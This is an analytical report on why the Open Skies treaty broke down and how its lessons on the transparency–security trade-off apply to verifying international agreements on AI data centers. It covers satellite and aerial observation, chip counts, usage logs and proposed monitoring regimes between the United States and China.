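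Pavlov was speaking at the treaty's fifth review conference, which Bosnia chaired in Vienna. It ended without a final document, and the eight Nordic and Baltic members blamed Belarus alone, linking its refusal to the war in Ukraine (Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna's *OSCC Review Conference* (2025)). They said that members should look ahead to full implementation once Russia's aggression had ceased. They did not say whether that would require Russia to rejoin, although flights over Russia would be impossible unless it did.

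The secretary general of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe was less hopeful, saying in OSCE's *Opening Remarks by the Secretary General* (2026), delivered in Vienna on 17 June, that the treaty had "effectively ceased to function". He is right about flights between rival states, which have stopped, but the members still carry out the procedures among themselves. Turkey's flight over Bosnia, for example, was scheduled for the week of his speech. Later in the speech, he listed instruments that governments should modernize, naming the Vienna Document and measures for local crises but not Open Skies.

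## What the disputes have in common

The treaty's members accepted the same rules, and in most of their disputes one side complained that the other gained more from those rules. According to research on arms control, such complaints can arise because the openness that reassures one state can expose the other to attack. This explains the American objection to Russia's cameras fairly well, but the collapse of the treaty less well.

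### Four kinds of unequal gain

Two states can follow identical rules and still gain unequally in four ways:

- Unequal access: one state sees less of the other's territory than the rules promise, because the other shortens, diverts or refuses flights.
- Unequal sensors: both states respect the resolution limit, but one has cameras that cover more ground or record more on each flight.
- Unequal targets: the places one state photographs are more useful to an attacker, or harder to protect, than the places the other photographs.
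- Unequal alternatives: one state already knows most of what the flights would show, from satellites, spies or public sources.

These inequalities compound one another. A picture is useful only if the aircraft can reach the place, the camera can record it, the place matters, and the observer does not already have a good picture of it. A country can therefore fly more often than its rival and still learn less.

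| Dispute | Access | Sensors | Targets | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliningrad sublimit | Russia enforced a 500-kilometer cap, so one flight could miss 2–23% of the region | No complaint | Small region with many bases | American satellites made up for the loss, but most allies had none |
| Georgian border strip | Russia kept aircraft 10 kilometers away | Wide-strip cameras could still see the ground | Mostly a quarrel over status | Little bearing |
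| Crimea | Other members would not fly there on Russian terms | No complaint | Russia was building up forces there | Satellites were the main substitute |
| 2019 exercise | Russia refused a flight after signing the plan | No complaint | Troops who would soon move on | Satellites might miss a short event |
| American limits on Hawaii | 900-kilometer cap | No complaint | Home of the Pacific Fleet | Russia's satellites were weaker |
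| Digital cameras | No complaint | Russia had them in 2016 and the United States did not | Ports, bases and infrastructure | Commercial images were about as sharp |
| Images of infrastructure | The treaty allowed them | Same cameras | Officials named no site, and American crews photographed similar places | Nobody published a comparison |
| Images for Washington after its exit | The United States would accept no flights but might see allies' pictures | No complaint | Russian territory only | American satellites already took sharper pictures |

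The treaty regulated access and sensors, so a member with a complaint about either could cite an article. It did not guarantee that the two sides would have equally valuable targets or equally good satellites. The two main reasons Washington gave for leaving in 2020, Russia's restrictions on flights and its photographing of American infrastructure, therefore called for different remedies. If Russia had lifted every restriction, American observers would have seen more of Russia, but Russian crews could still have photographed the same American ports with the same cameras.

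The evidence is also stronger on some points than on others. Russia acknowledged most of its restrictions and argued only about whether they were legal. The American claim depends mostly on the alternatives to the flights, and outsiders have the least evidence about those because governments keep secret what their satellites can see.

Unequal gain is not necessarily a negotiating mistake. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) names advantage over a rival as one of three purposes of arms control negotiations, along with disarmament and stability, and argues that policymakers have historically pursued several at once. Bush expected an advantage when he revived the idea of Open Skies in 1989.

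### The transparency–security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, when doing so would usually give them the same balance of power more cheaply than an arms race. They argue that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is insufficient because a state can prove it isn't cheating by giving its rival enough access. If inspections had no other effect, some level of inspection would make a deal possible no matter how tempting cheating was.

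The obstacle is that inspectors also learn other things. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, state A watches and state B may arm. The main results also hold when both states can arm, as they show in an online appendix. The numbers below are invented to make the logic easier to follow.

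Suppose that without a deal the two states would enter an arms race that costs them 100 in total. A deal saves that money, and A can give B up to 100 in concessions in their other disputes in return for not arming. Each secret attempt to arm costs B 10 and has a 10 percent chance of bringing it 650, so an attempt is worth 0.1 × 650 − 10 = 55 to B.

A can discover cheating in two ways. If the attempt succeeds, B reveals its new weapons in order to demand more. If the attempt fails, A's monitoring may still detect it, with probability m. The chance that B loses its reward is therefore 0.1 + 0.9m. For the deal to deter cheating, B's expected loss must be at least as large as its expected gain:

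(0.1 + 0.9m) × 100 ≥ 55

This gives m ≥ 0.5, so A must be able to detect at least half of the failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum amount that inspections can reveal, called the security requirement. B could openly expel the inspectors and then arm, which would also be worth 55, so B must get at least 55 of the 100 to stay in the deal. That leaves A at most 45. If the inspections taught A enough to improve its prospects in a war or an arms race by more than 45, A would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned. B can foresee this and will refuse such inspections.

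A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. That depends on how much A can detect by itself and how much useful military information B gives away for each extra percentage point of detection.

| Situation | A detects alone | Military gain to A per extra point | Minimum detection | Maximum detection B can allow | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections reveal little else | 30% | 1 | 50% | 75% | Yes |
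| Inspections reveal a lot else | 30% | 3 | 50% | 45% | No |
| The same, with better satellites | 45% | 3 | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| The same, with a narrower inspection tool | 30% | 1.5 | 50% | 60% | Yes |

In the second row, A needs 20 more points of detection, which would give it a military gain of 60, but any gain above 45 would tempt it to break the deal. Better satellites close the gap because inspectors then have to add only five points. A narrower inspection tool closes it because each point reveals less. The table leaves out that exposure makes B slightly more eager to cheat. If B loses as much as A gains, this raises the minimum by a few points in the rows where a deal is possible, but does not change any of the answers.

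Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without inspections.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them at its own factories. The eventual agreement relied on a sensor at a missile plant's exit to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

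Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would show France how weak British defenses were. Countries agreed more easily on battleship limits because spies and newspapers could report on ships that took years to build.

States have sometimes accepted considerable exposure, so the trade-off does not always prevent a deal. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A real fear of espionage can also be hard to tell from an excuse, since a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspectors would spy.

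### When better monitoring means better spying

A better sensor helps only if it improves detection more than it improves espionage. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) identifies three effects to consider when judging a new technology.

The technology may improve what a state can see without the other's consent, which makes agreements easier because the observed state is exposed anyway. It may also affect concealment, which could make agreements harder or easier. If a state becomes better at hiding violations, its rival will demand more intrusive inspections, but a state that becomes better at hiding unrelated secrets can let inspectors in with less risk.

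The third effect concerns what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which is whether the two sides can limit what an observer collects and prove that the limit holds. In her example of a human inspector, the host can decide where the inspector goes and for how long, but not where the inspector looks. It can confiscate the inspector's notes but can't erase what the inspector remembers. A mounted camera with a fixed view and resolution is easier to control.

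By this standard, the observation flights were unusually well controlled. Inspectors certified the cameras, the host's officials watched them in use, and the host received a copy of the images. Vaynman expects drones to do worse, because a drone could change course to photograph something else, and its owner would have to reveal secret technology to prove that it couldn't. She points out that even piloted aircraft with agreed sensors led to the complaint that Russia was gaining an intelligence advantage.

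The treaty's controls did not cover what analysts did with the images. Lieutenant General Stewart complained in 2016 about what Russia could do with "post-processing", and inspecting an aircraft could not show how Russia combined its pictures with other intelligence. Vaynman raises a similar problem with artificial intelligence. A state used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide, but now it can't be sure which harmless-looking details an adversary's software could piece together.

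Her argument about satellites, by contrast, implies that the flights should have become less of a threat to the United States. Once anyone can buy a picture of a base, its location is no longer secret, and an inspection there reveals less. Commercial satellites had nearly matched the treaty's resolution limit by 2016. But American officers grew more worried from 2015 onward, and the digital cameras explain only part of that.

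### Military targets in civilian surroundings

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how two features of a technology affect the trade-off. The first is how easily observers can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and the second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, inspection is riskier, because inspectors are likely to see other things that depend on it. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 types of weapon and weapon platform, some of which changed category over time.

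| | Few uses, mostly separate | Many uses, mixed with other forces and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements faced few obstacles | Warships and many conventional weapons: agreements relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones, cyber weapons: agreements almost always failed |

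Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right category a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons moved into it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, so the United States and the Soviet Union could not verify a ban without inspecting each other's spacecraft. By then, both depended on satellites for many military purposes, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspections could create an "unacceptable risk".

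Vaynman and Volpe also explain the success of SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. They argue that the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos, while its space rockets still launched from large, well-known sites. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites had to be good enough to see the silos, but they imply different lessons. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better satellites do not help much until there is a visible difference to record.

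Most of the forces that Open Skies flights looked for, such as tanks, artillery and aircraft, are easy to distinguish from civilian equipment, but they are widely used and close to other sensitive things. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements about such weapons to limit how much an inspector can see. Open Skies did so by limiting image resolution to 30 centimeters, setting flight quotas and requiring three days' notice. But these limits did not keep civilian sites out of the photographs. A camera that photographs a naval base also photographs the port and the power station next to it, and American officials complained about this.

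### Where the theory fits badly

The most basic difficulty is that Open Skies did not limit any weapons. In the model, A needs a minimum level of detection to catch B arming in secret. The treaty had no such minimum of its own because it did not ban arming, though its images could help members check compliance with agreements that did. Most of the violations the State Department alleged were refusals or restrictions of flights, which the observing team learned about from the officials who imposed them.

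Two suspicions did concern hidden conduct. General Rand thought Russia could keep raw images and sharpen them beyond the treaty's resolution limit, and Russia thought American allies would pass pictures to Washington. The model is relevant here because it deals with secret cheating, although neither suspicion was about weapons.

The model also leaves out the main benefit that the treaty's supporters claimed. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring cannot improve the observed state's position at its rival's expense, since a state would publish any information that helped it anyway, but they do not consider information that helps both sides. A government that is not planning an attack wants its neighbors to know this, and photographs of an empty border might convince them if a neighbor's crew took the pictures, but are unlikely to if the government took them itself. The treaty made this kind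 of evidence possible, and both states could benefit from it even if one learned more about the other's bases.

Another gap is that the model has only two states, while Open Skies had 34 members, and those without satellites had the most to learn. The historian James Cameron, who applied the theory to the treaty in Good Authority in 2020, judged that Washington had miscalculated the balance, partly by giving too little weight to what the allies gained. Canfil calls the treaty remarkable because it overcame the resistance to intrusive inspections that had frustrated many Cold War arms control efforts, by providing for flights over members' territory. If the trade-off had been severe for the United States from the start, the Senate probably would not have approved the treaty in 1993, and the flights probably would not have lasted 18 years.

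### The political explanation

The political quarrel between Russia and the other members may explain the collapse as well as the intelligence argument does. The disputes over Georgia and Crimea were about who owned territory, and no rule about cameras could have settled them. The United States had tolerated most of Russia's restrictions for years before it called them violations in 2017. Open Skies was also the second arms control agreement with Russia that Trump abandoned in two years, after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

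The timing does not fit either explanation perfectly. Relations between Russia and the West were already very bad in 2014, when observation flights were especially frequent, so hostility alone did not end them. Stewart's warnings came in 2015 and 2016, under President Obama, so the intelligence argument was not invented to justify Trump's decision. Biden had criticized the withdrawal but did not reverse it.

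The two explanations are also connected, because a photograph of a port does more harm to the country photographed when war seems more likely. In the numerical example, worsening relations could raise the military gain from each extra point of detection from 1 to 3 without any change in the cameras, and an agreement that had been acceptable would become impossible. On this reading, the annexation of Crimea made American officers less willing to accept flights that they had tolerated since 2002. This is plausible, but the officers did not give it as their reason.

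How much exposure to tolerate is a political judgment. Mark Daley, who applies the theory to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026), describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. He argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than seismology. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) likewise begins with why adversaries do or do not negotiate, then turns to how they could enforce an agreement.

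American conduct in Vienna suggests that the intelligence argument was only part of the reason for leaving the treaty. The United States approved Russia's digital cameras in 2016 and later the Tu-214ON, and it apparently never raised the photographs of infrastructure in the commission.

The intelligence argument explains Russia's exit even less well. By leaving, Moscow also ended its own flights over Europe, which was a great loss if the pictures were as valuable as Washington claimed. Russia's concern for equal status explains the decision better.

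## What an observer could learn about an AI data center

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Like the ports and power stations that American officers worried about in the 2010s, they are large, fixed and mostly civilian. An aircraft with the treaty's cameras could photograph any of them. The pictures would show roughly how much computing a site can support, but not what it is used for.

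### What is visible from above

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory, according to *Methodology*, a guide to how the research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites. The first is cooling equipment, which usually sits outside in rows of boxes or towers with fans on top because the chips give off so much heat. The second is a line of backup generators beside the building. The third is a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often indoors.

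The treaty's 30-centimeter resolution limit would suit this work well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists features that an analyst can recognize in images with 50-centimeter pixels, but Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or less for counting the fans on each cooling unit. Three days' notice of a flight would not help much in hiding cooling towers.

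Construction is the easiest thing to follow. In April 2025, the Emirati data center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Before the roof goes on, an observer may also see where the rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) will stand.

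It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. At Huawei's large site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored smears around the fans, which appear when the blades are moving because satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, one building had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were turning and cars were out front, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts it as operating from that month.

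Heat would be better evidence, and an aircraft could still record it in finer detail than commercial satellites. A thermal satellite launched in March 2026 has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, while the treaty allowed infrared scanners with a resolution of 50 centimeters. A scanner that sharp might show which cooling units were working.

Aerial photographs have already exposed one company that broke a rule. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The permits on offer covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The photographs could reveal the violation because turbines stand outdoors, but rules about AI training would concern what happens inside the data center.

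### What stays out of sight

Colossus 1 also shows how little the outside of a building reveals about its users. According to Epoch AI, the AI developer Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of the site's computing capacity. In mid-June, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* noted no major changes since February apart from some solar panels, so only the announcement revealed the new user.

When nobody announces who is using a data center, observers may have to guess. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes the chips at another large site in Inner Mongolia as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The same racks could be used to train a model, answer questions from the public or analyze intelligence for an army, and a photograph would not identify the model, the data or the customer.

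Even the outdoor equipment can mislead an observer. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size.

### From megawatts to chips

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, shows how much an observer can infer about a data center's chips from its power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power, the electrical capacity for its computing hardware, at 946 megawatts. By November 2026, it was the second largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), behind one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle.

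To estimate the number of chips, the observer divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers, networking and other equipment. SpaceX, which now owns the site through its AI business, gave both figures in the filing for its stock market listing. The processors it listed for Colossus 2 add up to at least 440,000, with about 830 megawatts of server power, or 1.89 kilowatts each. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the other computing equipment, which makes 2.15 kilowatts:

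946,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.15 kilowatts per chip = 440,000 chips

The result matches the filing because the calculation is circular. Epoch AI apparently reached 946 megawatts by adding 14 percent to the declared 830, so dividing by 1.14 recovers the number SpaceX gave. The pictures did add evidence about the half of those chips that were only planned when SpaceX filed. They showed cooling equipment and turbines, which gave Epoch AI reason to think the chips had arrived by June 2026.

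If a rival published nothing, an observer would have to start from its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment at Colossus 2 suggests about 850 megawatts of IT power, or 395,000 chips, 10 percent below the declared number. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For illustration, the table also assumes that the observer knows the power per chip to within a factor of 1.2.

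| Source of error | Range for the number of chips |
|---|---|
| None (850 megawatts, 2.15 kilowatts per chip) | 395,000 |
| Site power, within a factor of 1.4 | 282,000–553,000 |
| Power per chip, within a factor of 1.2 | 329,000–474,000 |
| Both, if the errors are independent | 270,000–580,000 |

In the worst case, the two errors multiply to a factor of 1.68. Independent errors rarely both reach their limits in the same direction, so the usual method is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root, which gives a factor of about 1.47. Most of the uncertainty comes from site power. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half the estimate. Epoch AI's cooling estimates were 77 to 118 percent of reference values, but it had adjusted its model using those values, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate.

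An observer could also mistake the type of chip. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips, many of them older, on 340 megawatts, or 1.48 kilowatts each. An observer who assumed the same mix at Colossus 2 would estimate about 575,000 chips, far too many, but would underestimate computing capacity by about 30 percent, because older chips do less computing per watt. The difference in computing per megawatt is larger between countries. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger.

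Some corrections come from information that aircraft could not collect. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites a company report of 1.4 gigawatts of total capacity for SpaceX, close to the 1.3 gigawatt sum of Epoch AI's figures for the two Memphis sites. For Horinger, Epoch AI relied on a report that racks in the area were about 76 percent full. In November 2026 it cut its estimates of the site's power from 184 to 170 megawatts and of the number of its main type of chip from 118,000 to 104,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. All these figures describe capacity, so they don't show how many of the chips are in use.

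### What each step of access adds and gives away

To learn more, a state needs its rival's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into those a state can use alone, such as satellites and intelligence about energy use; inspections, which need the host's consent; and reporting by the chips themselves, which needs rules about hardware.

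An overflight confirms that a declared site exists and is about the declared size. It also shows how fast the other side builds. Colossus 2, which started with an existing building, had its first 110,000 chips running about eight months after land clearing began, while Huawei's first building at Horinger took 20 months. The images also show vulnerable equipment that a site depends on, such as substations, gas turbines and cooling units. Satellites already show most of this, so an overflight reveals little new.

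A site visit can establish whether a building holds AI chips, even if it has no fans outside. Inspectors could start now, since they need no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as invasive, and remote video as relatively invasive only during setup. A visitor might notice how the operator cools and connects its chips, where a single failure would stop the site, and how good the security is. A visit to check on one company could also expose others that use the same site. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give foreign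 inspectors less physical access at more sensitive sites.

A chip count replaces the range of 270,000 to 580,000 with a single number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The count would also expose a country's bottlenecks by showing, for example, how many of its chips are old, broken or waiting for network equipment, and whether it depends on foreign suppliers.

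Counting chips at declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI's tracking covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). The rest is not necessarily hidden, but smaller sites are more numerous and harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

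Usage logs come closest to showing what the chips do. In "compute accounting", the operator records what its chips work on, and the other side checks some of the records, perhaps by running a sample of the work again. Both sides then see whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. The records have to be nearly complete. If the logs explain 95 percent of the chip time at a site with 440,000 chips over 90 days, the remaining 5 percent equals 22,000 chips working around the clock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so a 5 percent gap at one site could hide a large training run. To leave less than the equivalent of 5,000 chips unexplained, the logs would have to cover about 99 percent of the chip time.

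Logs also reveal the most to an observer. Daley argues that even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages would show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. A monitor could learn which sites do national security work and how quickly the state could mobilize its chips. Because observers can store the data, future software might extract more from it than an analyst could today.

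Baker and colleagues propose security features in the chips, or devices attached to them, that would check declared work without exposing models, data or code. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Rerunning a sample of the work also requires a computing center that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An early agreement is therefore feasible, but it would be more intrusive than one made after better tools exist.

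### Who would gain more, the United States or China

The four kinds of unequal gain that divided the treaty's members (access, sensors, targets and alternatives) would also apply to observation of AI data centers, but they would not all favor the same country.

The United States has fewer good alternatives to observation than China does, because China discloses less. American air quality permits often give the number and power of a site's backup generators, and sometimes include blueprints. The Memphis utility published the capacity of xAI's substations at Colossus 1, and SpaceX disclosed its chip counts to investors. In China, Epoch AI had to infer the opening date of one building at Horinger from a local government notice that construction was complete. Bush's 1989 argument that identical flights favor the more open society therefore holds for data centers.

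Satellites reduce that advantage. In August 2026, Epoch AI listed five high-resolution images of Colossus 2, the latest from June. By November, it listed seven of Horinger, the latest from August. A private institute could thus follow Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, about as well as Colossus 2, in Tennessee, and American intelligence agencies can presumably do better. The United States would probably learn a little more from overflights than China would, but neither would learn much.

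Equal numbers of visits would also cover a larger share of China's chips than of America's. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on Epoch AI's data, attribute about 1.12 million of the 20.2 million known AI chips to China. If they were all in sites as large as Horinger, ten visits would cover them. Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, so ten visits there would cover a smaller share of the country's chips, although they could cover more chips in total. The United States would still gain considerably, because China's total is less certain. China might refuse for fear of exposing its weakness, as Britain did between the wars.

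Even if both sides agreed to use the same cameras or monitoring devices, the country with better AI could probably infer more from the data they collected.

The biggest difference between the two sides is in what each could observe. Epoch AI estimates that China's Horinger data center has 7 percent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. A follower could learn from the leader's logs how the leader divides its chips between experiments and large training runs, and which directions it abandons. The leader would learn mainly how far behind the follower is. That would matter to Washington if it feared a sudden Chinese advance, but it would not help American companies build better models.

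The gap in chips is likely to last several years. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be about 11 percent of that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. This projection implies about 1 percent without smuggling. Chinese companies may also have Nvidia chips, in which case these figures overstate the gap in what China can use.

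Daley expects the country that is behind to welcome an arrangement for mutual warning, and the leader to have little reason to join if it thinks its lead could become permanent. On this reasoning, the United States would gain more from overflights and chip counts, and China more from usage logs. Exchanging usage logs would require Washington to give up the most, but would also give it the strongest evidence that China was keeping an agreement.

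## The treaty's rules applied to proposals for monitoring AI

Usage logs give the best evidence of what a data center's chips do, but they also expose the most. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a rival's AI computing while revealing less. None of the four main proposals is modeled on the Treaty on Open Skies, but the treaty's members had to settle many of the same questions, such as how often to observe, where, with what equipment, and who keeps the results.

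### Four proposals

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues divided AI monitoring into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and confirming that the state does no large-scale computing in secret, at known or hidden sites. They proposed six layers of evidence. A complete version of any one layer could accomplish both tasks, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

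| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
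| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did, and a trusted computing center reruns samples of it | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees can report violations confidentially | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Results depend on how well people lie |
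| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other, as it does now | It is hard to prove the findings to anyone else |

The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images as a supplement, and aerial photographs would presumably be one too.

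In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from the same month, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the pessimistic assumptions that developers will be able to split training among many small data centers, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Data centers would install hardware built only for verification, which is easier to examine for hidden functions than a general-purpose computer. The states would also set up a data center that both had verified, possibly on neutral ground, to run calculations on confidential records. Without seeing the model or the data, a state could then learn that a training run had stayed under a limit. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

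Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to postpone AI that is much smarter than humans, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The United States and China would lead an executive council. Members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor their use. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

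In August 2026, Daley considered a less ambitious bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without any cap on what they could build. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match. His main requirement is "filterability". Each monitoring channel must separate evidence of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the observed state must be able to check what observers collected, kept and disclosed. Daley cites a method that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture whether filterability would work against a hostile state.

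Daley's bargain is the closest of the four to Open Skies, because it is meant to provide warning rather than impose limits, but he never mentions the treaty. His examples are the nuclear test ban talks and the Biological Weapons Convention. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The summary of Baker and colleagues' report does not mention Open Skies either. Wasil and colleagues include aerial observation among their methods, but their precedents for remote sensing are satellite images used by nuclear inspectors and private analysts. Vaynman, whose work Daley builds on, discussed the treaty's flights.

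### How often to observe, and where

Under a rule like the treaty's equal flight rights, each country would be allowed the same number of data center inspections. Suppose the United States has 15 million AI chips and China has 1.12 million, and each inspection covers a site with 100,000. Ten inspections in each country would cover about 7 percent of American chips and 90 percent of Chinese chips. One inspection for every 100,000 chips would cover both countries fully, but the United States would have to accept 150 inspections and China about 11. China would probably object to equal numbers of inspections, and the United States to proportional ones.

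Equal quotas were easier to negotiate for the treaty because the United States and Russia are both very large, and each could accept 42 flights without looking like the loser. The treaty is therefore only modest evidence that equal quotas would work between unequal countries. It gives a clearer warning against rights that members must agree on every year. In 2018, Georgia's objection to a single Russian flight held up everyone's flights because members had to agree on the distribution annually. Inspection rights that continue until the members change them would avoid this.

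Inspectors could also skip the smaller sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and protecting trade secrets there, partly because American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. But if Harack and colleagues are right that developers will be able to split training among small sites, skipping those sites would leave a large gap in monitoring.

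The treaty also opened each member's whole territory, whereas most AI proposals rely on a list of declared sites. A similar draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would have states gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and check what they were being used for.

A government could leave a site off the list, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft includes challenge inspections, which let one state demand a visit to a place that another has not declared. Wasil and colleagues suggest using records of electricity use and customs data on imported components to find hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart add geophysical methods, which intelligence agencies already use to detect underground construction.

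The treaty's history supports a right to look anywhere, but Russia's use of safety and distance rules shows that the reasons allowed for refusing access would matter just as much. In 2019, Russia cited air safety near Orenburg and offered a flight too late to see the exercise. A data center operator could similarly cite fire safety, a customer's confidentiality or a cyberattack.

A delay could do even more harm at a data center. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as a leading Nvidia chip from 2022, and training runs at 40 percent of that speed.

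| Number of chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 69 hours |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

With the treaty's 72 hours' notice, inspectors could arrive after 10,000 chips had finished a run that the draft would ban. Real runs are less efficient at large scale and newer chips are faster, but in either case inspectors could still arrive too late. Visits can confirm how many chips a site has and whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring devices, but only the devices can track the work as it happens. Daley similarly argues that discovering a banned run after a developer has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to be a warning.

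### What observers may collect and keep

The treaty's 30-centimeter limit on image resolution was useful because inspectors from any member could test it with a calibration target on the ground. A similar limit for AI could cap how much data a monitoring device sends out, which both sides can also measure. A meter that reported a site's total power use once an hour, as a two-byte number, would send about 18 kilobytes a year, enough to show roughly how busy the site was. If meters sent a two-byte reading for each of 440,000 chips every second, they would send about 28 terabytes a year, and an analyst might be able to tell one job from another.

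The American complaint about Russia's cameras concerned the amount of data they collected and what analysts did with it later, neither of which the treaty limited. A limit on AI monitoring would need to cover both. The jointly verified data center in the Oxford proposal would address later analysis, provided that only answers left it and raw records did not. Members would also need equal access to the equipment, as they had under the treaty's rule on commercially available sensors. Baker and colleagues recommend open-source designs for security features in chips, which would reduce one country's need to trust the other's suppliers.

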